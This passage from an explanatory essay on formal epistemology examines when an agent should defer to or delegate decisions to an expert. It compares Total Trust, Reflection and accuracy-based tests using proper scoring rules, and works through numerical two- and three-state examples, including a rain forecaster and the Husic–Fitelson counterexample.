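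3. Now suppose the agent learns that the expert's estimate of that option's margin is at least m. No estimate is higher than m, so the expert must be a candidate who would pick this very option. But then the option pays exactly what the expert's pick pays, and its margin is 0. Total Trust requires her estimate to be at least m, which is above 0.

The original Sybil and Phan, who each had credence 0.8 that the other was the diligent one, show how this works. The expert's pick always pays −1, so the bet on a has a margin of 2 in state a and 0 in state b. Phan's credence in a is 0.8, so he estimates this margin at 1.6, and nobody estimates any margin higher. But Phan is the expert only in state b, where the margin is 0. If the agent learns that the expert's estimate is at least 1.6, she should conclude that the margin is actually 0.

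This version of the argument assumes that no candidate ever finds two options tied for best. Dorst and colleagues handle ties with a much longer proof that adds a small bonus to each option the expert picks. The bonus makes that option the expert's only favourite but is too small to make the agent want to delegate. They also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to the epistemic test. Molinari (2023) gave a simpler proof of this equivalence in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*.

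### What the expert's opinions have to be like

In the letter example, an agent could defer if her credence lay between the two that the expert might have. That condition can't be enough in general, because the expert who always loses has credence 0.2 or 0.8 in *a*, and an agent's credence of 0.5 lies between those too.

Dorst and colleagues find the missing condition by using the informed expert, who has learned what the expert's credences are. They prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when:

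- your credences are an average, with some choice of weights, of the credences you think the expert might have, and
- each of these candidates is itself an average of its own informed version and the other candidates that it leaves open.

In the two-state examples, the informed expert's credence in a is 1 if a is true and 0 if b is true. So if a is true, the expert's credence in a has to lie between the other candidate's credence in a and 1, and if b is true, it has to lie between 0 and the other candidate's.

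| Expert | Credence in a if a is true | Required range | Credence in a if b is true | Required range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Sybil and Phan, each confident of being diligent | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Sybil and Phan, each confident that the other is | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 |

The expert in the last row fails in both states, so no agent can totally trust that expert, whatever her own credences are.

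With three states it is harder to see at a glance whether an expert meets the condition. Dorst and colleagues give this example:

| | Credence in state 1 | Credence in state 2 | Credence in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in state 1 | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Expert in state 2 | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
| Expert in state 3 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

An agent who thinks the three states equally likely totally trusts this expert. If the middle row changes to 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, the expert still favours the true state every time, but no agent can totally trust this expert. A bet that pays 5 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −10 in state 3 shows why. In state 2 the expert now values the bet at (30 − 8 − 20)/16 = 1/8 and accepts. In states 1 and 3 the expert values it at −1/4 and −4 and declines. So the expert takes the bet only in state 2, which is a state where the bet loses 1. With the original middle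 row, the expert valued the bet at −13/16 in state 2 and would have declined it in every state.

The averaging condition also has a natural reading when several people have reasoned about the same problem and reached different answers. Each has a hunch but knows they might have reasoned badly. We can treat the informed version as the hunch of the person who reasoned well, and that person's actual credences as the hunch adjusted for their doubts. The condition then requires these credences to be a mixture of the person's own hunch and the considered opinions of the others. Sybil's 0.9, for example, gives a weight of 7/8 to her hunch (credence 1 in a) and 1/8 to Phan's credence of 0.2.

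Philosophers disagree about how much weight such a person should give to their own hunch. Some think that the person who reasoned well should keep it, and others think that everyone should end up with the same opinion. Total Trust is compatible with both views and with everything in between. But if we require the candidates to defer to the expert as well, Reflection only allows each of them to give the hunch all the weight or none.

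### Trusting a forecaster about rain

When the expert is certain to be immodest, the pragmatic test amounts to Reflection only if you defer to them on every question. If you defer on only some questions, trusting an expert can differ from copying their opinions even when the expert has no self-doubt.

*Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice, who can be completely certain of her own expertise. Her credence in rain tomorrow is 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0, with probabilities 1/15, 1/3, 2/5 and 1/5 respectively. You can picture these probabilities as shares of 30 equally likely days.

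| Alice's credence in rain | Days out of 30 | Rainy days among them | Your credence after hearing hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

It rains on 12 of the 30 days, so your credence before you hear from her is 0.4. You don't satisfy Reflection, because a forecast of 0.75 raises your credence only to 0.7. But you do trust her about rain. If you learn that her credence is *at least* 0.75, 12 days remain, 9 of them rainy, and your credence becomes exactly 0.75. If you learn that it is at most 0.25, 18 days remain, 3 of them rainy, and your credence falls to 1/6. Your credence also stays within the bound you learn at the other thresholds.

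The days in the table describe your opinions rather than Alice's track record. As a comment on *Local Trust* explains, what matters is how you would react to her credences, whether or not she is well calibrated.

Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. You could decide whether to buy it without hearing from Alice, let her decide, or hear her forecast and then decide. The table gives the total expected gain from each policy over the 30 days.

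| Price of the ticket | You decide without hearing Alice | Alice decides | You hear Alice, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a price of 0.72, the three credences give different results. Without hearing Alice's forecast, you don't buy. She buys on the 12 days when her credence is at least 0.75, paying 8.64 and collecting 9. If you hear her forecast, you buy only on the 2 days when she is certain, paying 1.44 and collecting 2. So your credence after hearing hers is the most useful, followed by hers and then your original credence. If you satisfied Reflection towards her, the last two columns would always be equal, and your own judgement would add nothing to hers.

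Alice passes at this price only because of the days when she is certain. Without those days, her tickets would pay off on 7 days out of 10, so she would lose money at any price between 0.7 and 0.75. Over all 30 days, she gains 9 − 12t at a price t between 0.25 and 0.75. This is never negative and always more than the 12 − 30t you would get by buying every time.

Decisions about rain are equivalent to decisions about buying tickets. For example, moving the village fair indoors loses 8 if the day is dry (2 instead of 10) and gains 12 if it rains (2 instead of −10), which is the same as buying 20 tickets on rain at 0.4 each. If there are more than two options, we can discard any that would never be best and order the rest from the best in dry weather to the best in rain. Each step along the list then amounts to buying more tickets, at a higher price per ticket than in the step before. Alice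 does at least as well as you at every price, so you should let her make any decision whose payoffs depend only on whether it rains.

You can disagree with a forecaster much more and still trust them in this way. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a paper about when to delegate decisions to AI systems, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe someone with credence 0.5 in rain who thinks that a forecasting system is badly underconfident. She is sure that its credence is 0.6 if it will rain and 0.4 if it won't. She should let the system decide whether to buy a ticket on rain, whatever the price. At a price of 0.9 the system never buys, but she wouldn't buy without hearing the forecast either, so she loses nothing by delegating. If she heard a forecast of 0.6, though, she would want to buy the ticket that the system turns down.

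### How far trust on one question goes

Your trust in Alice doesn't extend to bets that depend on her forecast as well as on the weather. Suppose a ticket on rain costs 0.72, and the sale is void unless her credence is exactly 0.75. She would buy it. But whenever the sale stands, your credence in rain is 0.7, so you expect to lose 0.02. You would decline the ticket, so you don't defer to her on every question.

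Dorst and colleagues proved less about deference on one question than about deference on everything. Their result about accuracy still holds, so you totally trust an expert about a particular quantity exactly when you expect the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable score. They also showed that if you would let an expert make every decision that depends on a question, you totally trust the expert about that question. They conjectured, but did not prove, that totally trusting an expert about a question is enough to make you let the expert make all those decisions.

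*Local Trust* presents trust and delegation as matching on a single question without mentioning that part of this is a conjecture. In Alice's case the argument from tickets proves the match, because rain is a yes-or-no question. But if the question is how many millimetres of rain will fall, decisions no longer reduce to tickets on a single proposition. The proof for deference on everything doesn't work here either, because it applies Total Trust to an option's margin over the expert's pick, and that margin depends on what the expert thinks as well as on how much it rains. Someone who trusts the forecaster only about rainfall need not trust her estimate of the margin.

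## The bet you would refuse although you trust the expert on every proposition

A decision that depends on a yes-or-no question can be broken down into bets on a single proposition. With three or more states, a bet can depend on several propositions at once, and trusting the expert about each of them may not be enough to justify deferring on the bet. Dorst conjectured that it would be enough if the trust extended to conditional credences. Dorst and colleagues refuted this with a three-state example that Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson found computationally.

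| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's credences in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Agent's credences in every state | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 |

The agent can take the bet in the last row or decline it and get 0. In state 2, the expert estimates its payoff at 0.15 × 29 − 0.70 × 3 − 0.15 × 13 = 0.3. The expert's estimates in states 1 and 3 are 6.9 and 0.6, so the expert takes the bet whichever state is actual. The agent's own estimate is

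0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26,

so she would rather decline the bet than let the expert decide. The expert therefore fails the pragmatic test.

Yet the agent satisfies Simple Trust for every proposition. Take the proposition that state 1 is actual, in which the expert's credence is 0.45 in state 1, 0.15 in state 2 and 0.30 in state 3. If the agent learns that this credence is at least 0.30, she can rule out state 2, and her own credence in state 1 rises to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.27), or about 0.39. If she learns that it is at least 0.45, she becomes certain of state 1. If she learns only that it is at least 0.15, she can rule out nothing, but her credence of 0.17 already exceeds that threshold. The same checks succeed for states 2 and 3, and for upper limits on the expert's credence. The upper limits also cover the propositions that are true in two states, since each is the negation of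 a proposition true in only one.

She also satisfies Dorst's stronger principle, which requires your credence in q to be at least t after you learn both p and that the expert's credence in q given p is at least t.

### Tickets sold as a bundle

We can think of the bet as a bundle of tickets, each of which pays 1 if its state occurs. The bundle costs 13 and contains 42 tickets on state 1 and 10 on state 2. It gains 42 − 13 = 29 in state 1, loses 13 − 10 = 3 in state 2, and loses the whole 13 in state 3.

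Suppose someone instead sells the two kinds of ticket separately, at 0.20 for each ticket on state 1 and 0.46 for each ticket on state 2. The total price is still 13, but the expert can now choose which kind to buy. The expert buys only the tickets on state 1 in states 1 and 3, and only the tickets on state 2 in state 2. The agent expects to gain about 6.5 from these choices. If she chose for herself, she would buy only the tickets on state 2, for an expected gain of 1, so she is happy to delegate.

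The bundle removes this choice. When the expert's credence in one of the two states is low, the credence in the other is high enough to make up for it, so the expert values the bundle at 19.9, 13.3 or 13.6, always more than 13. The expert therefore buys in every state, and the agent learns nothing from the purchase about which state she is in. The agent herself values the bundle at only 12.74.

Total Trust requires the agent to trust the expert about every quantity, which she can do only if her credences are a weighted average of the expert's possible credences. They are not, even though her 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 each lie within the range of the expert's credences for the corresponding state. To reach 0.56 for state 2, an average has to give the middle row a weight of about 0.77. The other two rows then share the remaining 0.23, and the average credence in state 1 is at least 0.185, which is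 more than her 0.17.

### More accurate about every proposition

Levinstein (2023) proved in *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* that you trust someone about a question exactly when you expect them to be at least as accurate as you are on every good measure. Dorst and colleagues use a version in which the question is whether some proposition is true, and trusting means satisfying Simple Trust for that proposition. The good measures are the continuous, strictly proper scores on which a credence closer to the truth always does better. You expect equal accuracy only if you are certain that the expert's credence matches yours.

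Since the agent satisfies Simple Trust, the theorem applies to her. The Brier score illustrates it:

| Proposition | Agent's credence | Her expected score for herself | Her expected score for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 is actual | 0.17 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| State 2 is actual | 0.56 | 0.246 | 0.055 |
| State 3 is actual | 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.090 |

She expects the expert to be much more accurate about all three, and the theorem guarantees that the expert also does better on every other score in the class. The guarantee also covers measures of overall accuracy that add up the scores for the separate propositions, the kind philosophers who work on accuracy usually favour.

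So this expert fails the pragmatic test but passes an epistemic test that covers only credences in propositions. Adding up scores for separate propositions is like selling the tickets separately. The expert does well on each one, but the total doesn't measure how well the expert values the bundle.

### A score adds up losses on bets

To see how to close this gap, it helps to know what goes into a strictly proper score. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every such score for a credence has the same form. Imagine tickets that pay 1 if it rains, offered at every price t between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain is x buys the tickets that cost less than x. If it rains, the mistake was to decline the tickets priced between x and 1, each of which would have gained 1 − t. If it stays dry, the mistake was to buy the tickets priced between 0 and x, each of which lost t. The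 score is the total of these losses, with some weight m(t) for each price:

- score if it rains = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt
- score if it stays dry = ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt

Choosing a score means choosing the weights. If every price has weight 2, we get the Brier score, and a credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, as before. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that the logarithmic score, another popular choice, puts infinite weight at the ends of the scale. According to Dorst and colleagues, Levinstein showed in 2017 that we can read such a score as the expected practical loss from having a given credence when you don't yet know which decision you will face.

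Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, extended Schervish's theorem from credences to estimates of any quantity. Dorst and colleagues had already used the result in 2021. Instead of a ticket on rain, imagine a claim that pays whatever the quantity turns out to be, such as 1 for each millimetre of rain. Someone who estimates the quantity at x buys the claim at any price below x. If the true value is k, the mistakes are at the prices between x and k, and each costs the distance from the price to k:

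score = ∫ |k − t| m(t) dt, over the prices t between x and k.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 2014 that scores of this form are strictly proper. Campbell-Moore proved the converse for scores that meet a continuity condition. The hard part is showing that the weight on a price does not depend on the true value. Suppose someone divides all her credence between two possible values, k and r, so that her estimate is exactly t. Strict propriety implies that she expects t to score better than any other estimate. Her expected score must therefore be level at t, which is possible only if the weight on price t is the same for k as for r.

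### A score on which the agent comes out ahead

We can now score estimates of the bet's payoff by squared error, which is the Brier score applied to estimates. The agent expects the expert to score 139.1 and herself to score 193.6. So she still expects the expert to be more accurate, even about the bet on which she would overrule the expert.

To see why, suppose that taking the bet costs an additional price. A negative price means that someone pays her to take it.

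| Price | Expert takes the bet in | Expected gain if the expert decides | Expected gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | every state | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0 | every state | −0.26 | 0 |
| 0.2 | every state | −0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | states 1 and 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | state 1 | 4.08 | 0 |
| 10 | no state | 0 | 0 |

The agent expects to do better than the expert only at prices between −0.26 and 0.3. The expert does better at prices from 0.3 to 6.9, because the expert avoids the bet in state 2 but still takes it in state 1, where it pays 29. Squared error weights all prices equally, so the expert's large advantage at higher prices outweighs the agent's small advantage around 0.

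Dorst and colleagues instead give prices between −0.1 and 0.1 a weight of 1 and all other prices a weight of 0.001. The resulting score depends heavily on whether an estimate is on the correct side of 0 and very little on how close it is otherwise. The agent now expects a score of 1.082 for herself and 1.107 for the expert. At the heavily weighted prices, she expects the expert's decisions to lose about 0.052 more than her own. At all other prices she expects them to lose less, but the low weights reduce that difference to only about 0.027.

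The same method works whenever Total Trust fails. Dorst and colleagues prove that, for any quantity X, you totally trust the expert about X exactly when you expect the expert's estimate of X to be at least as accurate as yours, as measured by every strictly proper score for estimates that meets the continuity condition. You expect equal accuracy only if you are certain the two estimates are the same.

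The idea behind the proof is to compare decisions one price at a time. Suppose first that the agent totally trusts the expert about X:

1. At a price t above her own estimate, she would not buy the claim on X. The expert buys it when the expert's estimate is above t. By Total Trust, she expects X to be worth at least t in those cases, so she does not expect to lose by leaving the purchase to the expert.
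2. At a price t below her own estimate, she would buy the claim. The expert declines it when the expert's estimate is t or lower. By Total Trust, she expects X to be worth at most t in those cases, so again she does not expect to lose.
3. The difference between the two expected scores is a weighted total of these comparisons. None of them favours the agent, so the total can't favour her either, whatever the weights.

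If Total Trust fails for X, then at some price the agent expects the expert's decision to be worse than her own. The model has finitely many states, so the expert has finitely many possible estimates, and the agent expects the same throughout a small range of prices. She therefore expects her own estimate to do better than the expert's under a score that gives this range enough weight.

Trusting the expert about every quantity is equivalent to letting the expert make every decision. So if the epistemic test covers estimates and allows any weights, it has the same result as the pragmatic test for every agent and every expert.

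### Gambles on which the agent and the expert disagree

This proof scores one quantity at a time, whereas Molinari scores all of a person's opinions together, using a measure that the philosopher Jason Konek devised. A gamble is a gain or loss for each state, and a person accepts a gamble if she expects it to pay at least 0. She makes a mistake if she accepts a gamble that loses or refuses one that would not have lost. Her inaccuracy is the weighted total size of these mistakes over all possible gambles. Some gambles have more weight than others, but a gamble and its reverse must have the same weight.

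When we subtract the agent's expected inaccuracy from the expert's, every gamble on which they agree cancels out. Two weighted totals remain, both calculated from the agent's credences:

- For gambles that she accepts, the payoff she expects to miss in the states where the expert refuses.
- For gambles that she refuses, the loss she expects to suffer in the states where the expert accepts.

Total Trust ensures that neither total is above 0, so the expert can't score as less accurate. In the three-state example, the agent refuses the bet and the expert always accepts it, which adds 0.26 to the second total before weighting. The reverse bet pays −29, 3 and 13 in the three states. The agent would accept it and the expert always refuses it, which adds 0.26 to the first total.

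A single gamble makes no difference to a total over infinitely many gambles. Molinari therefore also proves that if Total Trust fails for one gamble, it fails for a whole cluster of nearby gambles, and a score can be chosen that weights that cluster as heavily as necessary.

### Is the epistemic test still about accuracy?

If a score is an average of losses on bets, the epistemic test may be only the pragmatic test restated. There is an even shorter way to turn one into the other, since, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out, any decision problem generates a proper score. We can score a set of credences by how much we lose by choosing the option with the highest expected value on those credences instead of the option that is best in the actual state.

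In the three-state bet, declining loses 29 in state 1, while accepting loses 3 in state 2 and 13 in state 3. The agent declines, so she expects to score 0.17 × 29 = 4.93. She expects the expert, who accepts, to score 0.56 × 3 + 0.27 × 13 = 5.19. The difference is the 0.26 that she expects to lose by delegating.

This score is proper because everyone expects their own choice to lose least. It isn't strictly proper, since people who make the same choice get the same score, but adding a tiny multiple of the Brier score fixes that without changing the result. It also jumps when a small change in someone's credences changes their choice. The score that Dorst and colleagues use avoids the jump by spreading the decision over a range of prices. But if every strictly proper score for a whole set of credences counts as a measure of accuracy, including scores that jump, then the epistemic test already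 includes every decision.

Dorst and colleagues find it intuitive that you prefer to use an expert's opinions in decisions *because* you expect those opinions to be more accurate. If the equivalence holds because expecting greater accuracy just means expecting to do better at every price, then expecting greater accuracy can't be the reason you expect to do better.

One reply is that the definition of a strictly proper score does not mention bets. It only requires everyone to expect their own estimate to do better than any other fixed estimate, and the connection with bets is a theorem. We can also describe these scores without prices. If we draw a curve that bends upwards and the straight line that touches it at your estimate, your score is the height of the curve above the line at the true value. For example, the curve y = x² gives squared error. Statisticians call these scores Bregman divergences.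 According to *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), they are, under mild conditions, exactly the measures suitable for estimating an average, and people use such measures to fit statistical models whether or not anyone is betting. Campbell-Moore connects this description with the betting one for credences by showing that the weight on each price is how sharply the curve bends at that point.

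The pragmatic test covers decisions with any number of options, not just whether to buy a claim at a price, and this also counts against the suspicion. Getting from Total Trust to those decisions takes a separate proof, whose counterpart for a single question is only a conjecture. Dorst and colleagues also left open whether Levinstein's practical reading of scores extends from credences to estimates. Campbell-Moore's formula directly gives such a reading for a claim offered at different prices, but it doesn't directly do so for decisions with many options.

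So the equivalence is a substantial result, but it gives limited support to the idea that accuracy explains the preference for delegating. This is because the scores that expose this expert are the ones that heavily weight the prices at which the expert decides badly.

### Accuracy as true guesses

Horowitz's forthcoming book *Guesswork* (2026) proposes an account of accuracy that does not start from scores. She reviews objections to scores, including Berker's complaint that they treat rational belief as a gamble, in which gains on one bet can make up for losses on another. Maher and Gibbard have objected that the value these scores measure goes far beyond accuracy.

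On her account, your credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. Someone gives you two propositions, and you have to pick one, aiming only to pick a true one. Your credences license you to guess the proposition you are more confident of, or either one if you are equally confident of both. The guess counts for or against your accuracy only if exactly one of the propositions is true. Someone licensed to guess either one counts as more accurate than someone licensed to guess only the falsehood, and less accurate than someone licensed to guess only the truth.

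By this standard, the expert in the three-state example is at least as accurate as the agent on every question about the states, whichever state is actual. Suppose the choice is between state 1 and state 3. The agent guesses state 3, and so does the expert if state 3 is actual. If state 1 is actual, the expert is equally confident of both and could guess either, which is better than the agent's false guess. Guesses depend only on which of two credences is higher, so we can't tell from them how the expert values a bundle.

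This changes if we add a wheel with 42 equally likely slots. The agent and the expert both know that the wheel is fair and has nothing to do with the state. Now consider two propositions:

- W: state 1 is actual, or state 2 is actual and the wheel stops on one of slots 1 to 10.
- V: the wheel stops on one of slots 1 to 13.

Everyone's credence in V is 13/42, or about 0.310. The expert's credence in W is 0.474, 0.317 or 0.324, depending on the state, so the expert always guesses W. The agent's credence in W is 0.303, so she guesses V. Her credence that V is true and W is false is 0.124, and her credence that W is true and V is false is 0.117, so she expects her own guess to be better. The exact difference multiplied by 42 is again 0.26.

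So on Horowitz's account we can detect the problem with this expert by using one question, without averaging over bets or choosing weights. We could then require the agent to expect the expert's guess to be at least as good as her own on every such question. Sceptics may still say that this amounts to the same bet, but the question is only about which of two propositions is true.

The wheel also answers the objection that accuracy concerns only how close credences are to the truth, not estimates of a bet's payoff. W is an ordinary proposition, and the agent does not satisfy Simple Trust for it, because she knows that the expert's credence in W is at least 0.316 while her own is 0.303. By Levinstein's theorem, there is a strictly proper score for credences on which she does not expect the expert to be more accurate about W. A wheel with enough slots can produce such a proposition for any bet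 on which Total Trust fails. The agent trusted the expert on every proposition in the original model only because that model had so few of them.

We still need a score with suitable weights. She expects a Brier score of 0.180 for the expert's credence in W and 0.211 for her own.

### Which scores are reasonable?

The two tests agree only if the agent considers every strictly proper score that meets the continuity condition. Dorst and colleagues offer three ways to justify this and do not choose between them. A subjectivist can say that people are free to decide how they value accuracy, and that deferring to an expert means expecting the expert to do better however you decide. An objectivist can say that there is one correct measure but that reasonable people may be unsure which it is, so deference has to hold up under any such uncertainty. A supervaluationist can say that it is indeterminate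 which measure is correct, and that the expert is determinately more accurate only if the expert is more accurate on every candidate measure.

All three need the class of scores to be very wide. With the band of prices that Dorst and colleagues use, the agent does better overall than the expert only if prices inside the band are weighted more than about 525 times as heavily as prices outside it. Widening the band to every price at which she does better than the expert still requires a ratio of about 175. Even if the weights could vary by a factor of 100, which is quite permissive, the agent should still expect the expert to be more accurate about this bet.

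Others argue that the Brier score is the only reasonable one (Dorst and colleagues cite Joyce and Pettigrew). A simple argument supports squared error, its counterpart for estimates. If accuracy is closeness to the truth, then two estimates that miss by the same distance should be equally inaccurate. Squared error and its multiples are the only scores with this feature that are strictly proper for estimates of every quantity. The score with the heavily weighted band lacks the feature because it penalizes a miss that crosses the band far more than an equally large miss elsewhere.

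But distance isn't always what we care about. An estimate that is 50,000 too high seems worse for a house worth 100,000 than for one worth 2 million. Statisticians haven't agreed on a single score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* observes that different proper scores often rank the same forecasts differently, and finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to all others.

Dorst and colleagues also defend the wide class of scores by the results it gives. They show that doing better on the Brier score alone does not guarantee even Simple Trust, so anyone who wants deference and accuracy to be tightly connected has a reason to accept many scores. This won't persuade someone who has independent reasons to favour squared error. That person can say that the agent expects the expert's estimate of the bet's value to be closer to the truth than her own, and that she is still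 right to refuse the bet, because a single decision depends only on whether an estimate is above or below the price.

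## Being closer to the truth without deciding better

"Closer to the truth" can mean several things, and only some of them have much to do with deciding well. There are four claims we might make in comparing the agent with the expert:

- One of them is closer to the truth in every state.
- The agent expects one of them to be more accurate on a particular score, such as the Brier score.
- She expects one of them to be more accurate on every strictly proper score.
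- She expects one of them to do better at a particular decision.

When the expert always takes the losing bet, an agent at 50-50 can make all four claims in her own favour. With other numbers, she can make some of the claims but not others. Examples below without a cited source are new calculations.

### More accurate on every score, but not in every state

Suppose the agent's credence in a is 0.9. The expert's credence in a is 0.2 if a is true and 0.6 if b is true.

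| State | Agent's credence in the state | Agent's Brier score for a | Expert's Brier score for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The agent expects a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 for herself and 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.612 for the expert. But if b is true, the expert is closer to the truth, since the expert's error is 0.6 and hers is 0.9.

She also expects to be more accurate on every other strictly proper score, because the expert's credence in a is lower when a is true than when a is false, and letting such an expert make the decisions about tickets on a never helps.

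She also does better on the even bet. The expert backs b if a is true and a if b is true, so delegating loses 1 for certain, while her own bet on a has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At other prices, she does better only in expectation. If a ticket on a costs 0.7, she buys it and expects to gain 0.2, whereas the expert declines it whether a or b is true. If b is true, she loses 0.7 that she would have kept by delegating.

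### Closer in both states, but tied on the even bet

Now suppose the agent's credence in a is 0.8, and the expert's is 0.6 if a is true and 0.9 if b is true. The agent is closer to the truth in both states. If a is true, she is off by 0.2 and the expert by 0.4. If b is true, she is off by 0.8 and the expert by 0.9. Her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the expert's is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.29.

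Yet she doesn't mind who places an even bet. Both of them would bet on a whichever state is actual, and that bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her. Tickets on a at other prices can break the tie:

| Price of the ticket | Expert buys in | Expected gain if the expert decides | Expected gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both states | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | b only | −0.14 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | b only | −0.17 | 0 |
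| 0.95 | neither state | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.7, the expert buys only when the ticket is worthless, so delegating has an expected value of 0.2 × (−0.7) = −0.14. Without delegating, the agent buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

With two states, whoever is closer to the truth in both never makes the worse choice. We saw this for the expert whose credence in the true state is 0.9 or 0.8, and the same argument works here with the roles reversed. But both parties may choose equally well. The choice on an even bet depends only on which side of 0.5 a credence falls, and here every credence in a is above 0.5, so testing this expert on even bets alone would never reveal a problem.

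### Closer on every proposition, but worse at a bet

With three states, a person can be closer to the truth about every proposition, whatever happens, and still make the worse choice. Suppose the agent thinks the three states equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state 1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Expert's credences in state 2 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
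| Expert's credences in state 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Agent's credences in every state | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff of the bet | 6 | −1 | −4 |

In each row, the expert's credence is below 1/3 in the true state and above 1/3 in each of the two false states. So the agent is closer to the truth about each state, and therefore about each proposition that is true in two of them.

In *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) calls a measure of overall accuracy truth-directed if it always gives a better score to one person than another when the first is at least as close to the truth on every proposition and closer on some. The agent is certain to be more accurate than the expert on every such measure.

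Suppose she can take the bet in the last row or decline it and get 0. She values it at (6 − 1 − 4)/3 = 1/3, so she would take it. The expert values it as follows:

- In state 1: 0.32 × 6 − 0.34 × 1 − 0.34 × 4 = 0.22, so the expert takes it and gains 6.
- In state 2: 0.34 × 6 − 0.02 × 1 − 0.64 × 4 = −0.54, so the expert declines it.
- In state 3: 0.36 × 6 − 0.36 × 1 − 0.28 × 4 = 0.68, so the expert takes it and loses 4.

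Delegating is therefore worth (6 + 0 − 4)/3 = 2/3, twice what she expects from deciding alone. The expert's advantage comes from a mistake in state 2, where the expert is fairly confident of state 3. The bet loses in both states, and loses more in state 3, so the mistake leads the expert to decline the bet, which is the right decision.

The agent is not closer to the truth about every *quantity*. In state 2 the bet pays −1, and the expert's estimate of −0.54 is closer to that than her estimate of 1/3. But she is closer in the other two states, and she expects a squared error of 17.56 for her own estimate and 18.51 for the expert's. So she expects her estimate of this bet to be more accurate by squared error, but she would still rather let the expert decide whether to take it.

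This doesn't mean she defers to the expert. Suppose a ticket on state 2 costs 0.2. She would buy it, for an expected gain of 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13. The expert's credence in state 2 is 0.34 in state 1, 0.02 in state 2 and 0.36 in state 3. So the expert buys the ticket in states 1 and 3, where it is worthless, and declines it in state 2, where it pays. Delegating has an expected value of (−0.2 + 0 − 0.2)/3, or about −0.13.

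Meteorologists have studied a practical version of the problem. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* considers a fruit grower who has three actions for protecting an orchard and faces three possible states involving frosts and freezes. More accurate forecasts can be worth less to this grower than less accurate ones. In general, when there are more than two states, the ranking of forecasts by accuracy doesn't determine their ranking by value.

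### An expert who is always closer but still should not decide

The same thing can happen when the expert is the one who is closer. Dorst and colleagues say of the expert with credence 0.9 or 0.8 in the true state that this expert is closer than the agent on every proposition in every state, and that the agent would therefore "obviously" prefer to hand over her decisions. In that example she would, but the inference is safe only because there are two states. Here is a three-state expert for whom it fails, again with an agent who thinks the states equally likely:

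| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in state 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expert's credences in state 2 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Expert's credences in state 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Payoff of the bet | 4 | −1 | −4 |

This expert always has credence above 1/3 in the true state and below 1/3 in each false state. The agent values the bet at (4 − 1 − 4)/3 = −1/3 and declines. The expert also declines in states 1 and 3, valuing the bet at −0.29 and −0.37. But in state 2 the expert values it at 0.33 × 4 − 0.65 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.59, takes it and loses 1. Delegating is worth −1/3, so the agent would rather decline the bet herself.

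In state 2 the expert has almost ruled out state 3, which is an improvement on the agent's opinion. But state 3 is the bet's biggest danger, and the expert's estimate of the chance of winning 4 is nearly the same as the agent's, so the improvement leads the expert to choose worse.

In Husic and Fitelson's example, the agent only *expected* the expert to be more accurate about each proposition. Here she is certain of it, and she still shouldn't let the expert make every decision.

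### More accurate on one score

We learn even less from an expected advantage on a single score. Levinstein describes how the ranking of two advisers can reverse when the score changes. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 that her favourite team won, and she would adopt the credence of either adviser, Bob or Carol, if she heard it. Bob's credence is 0.75 or 0.25, with equal probability. Carol probably knows nothing useful, so her credence is 0.5 with probability 0.8, but she may know the result, so it is 1 or 0 with probability 0.1 each.

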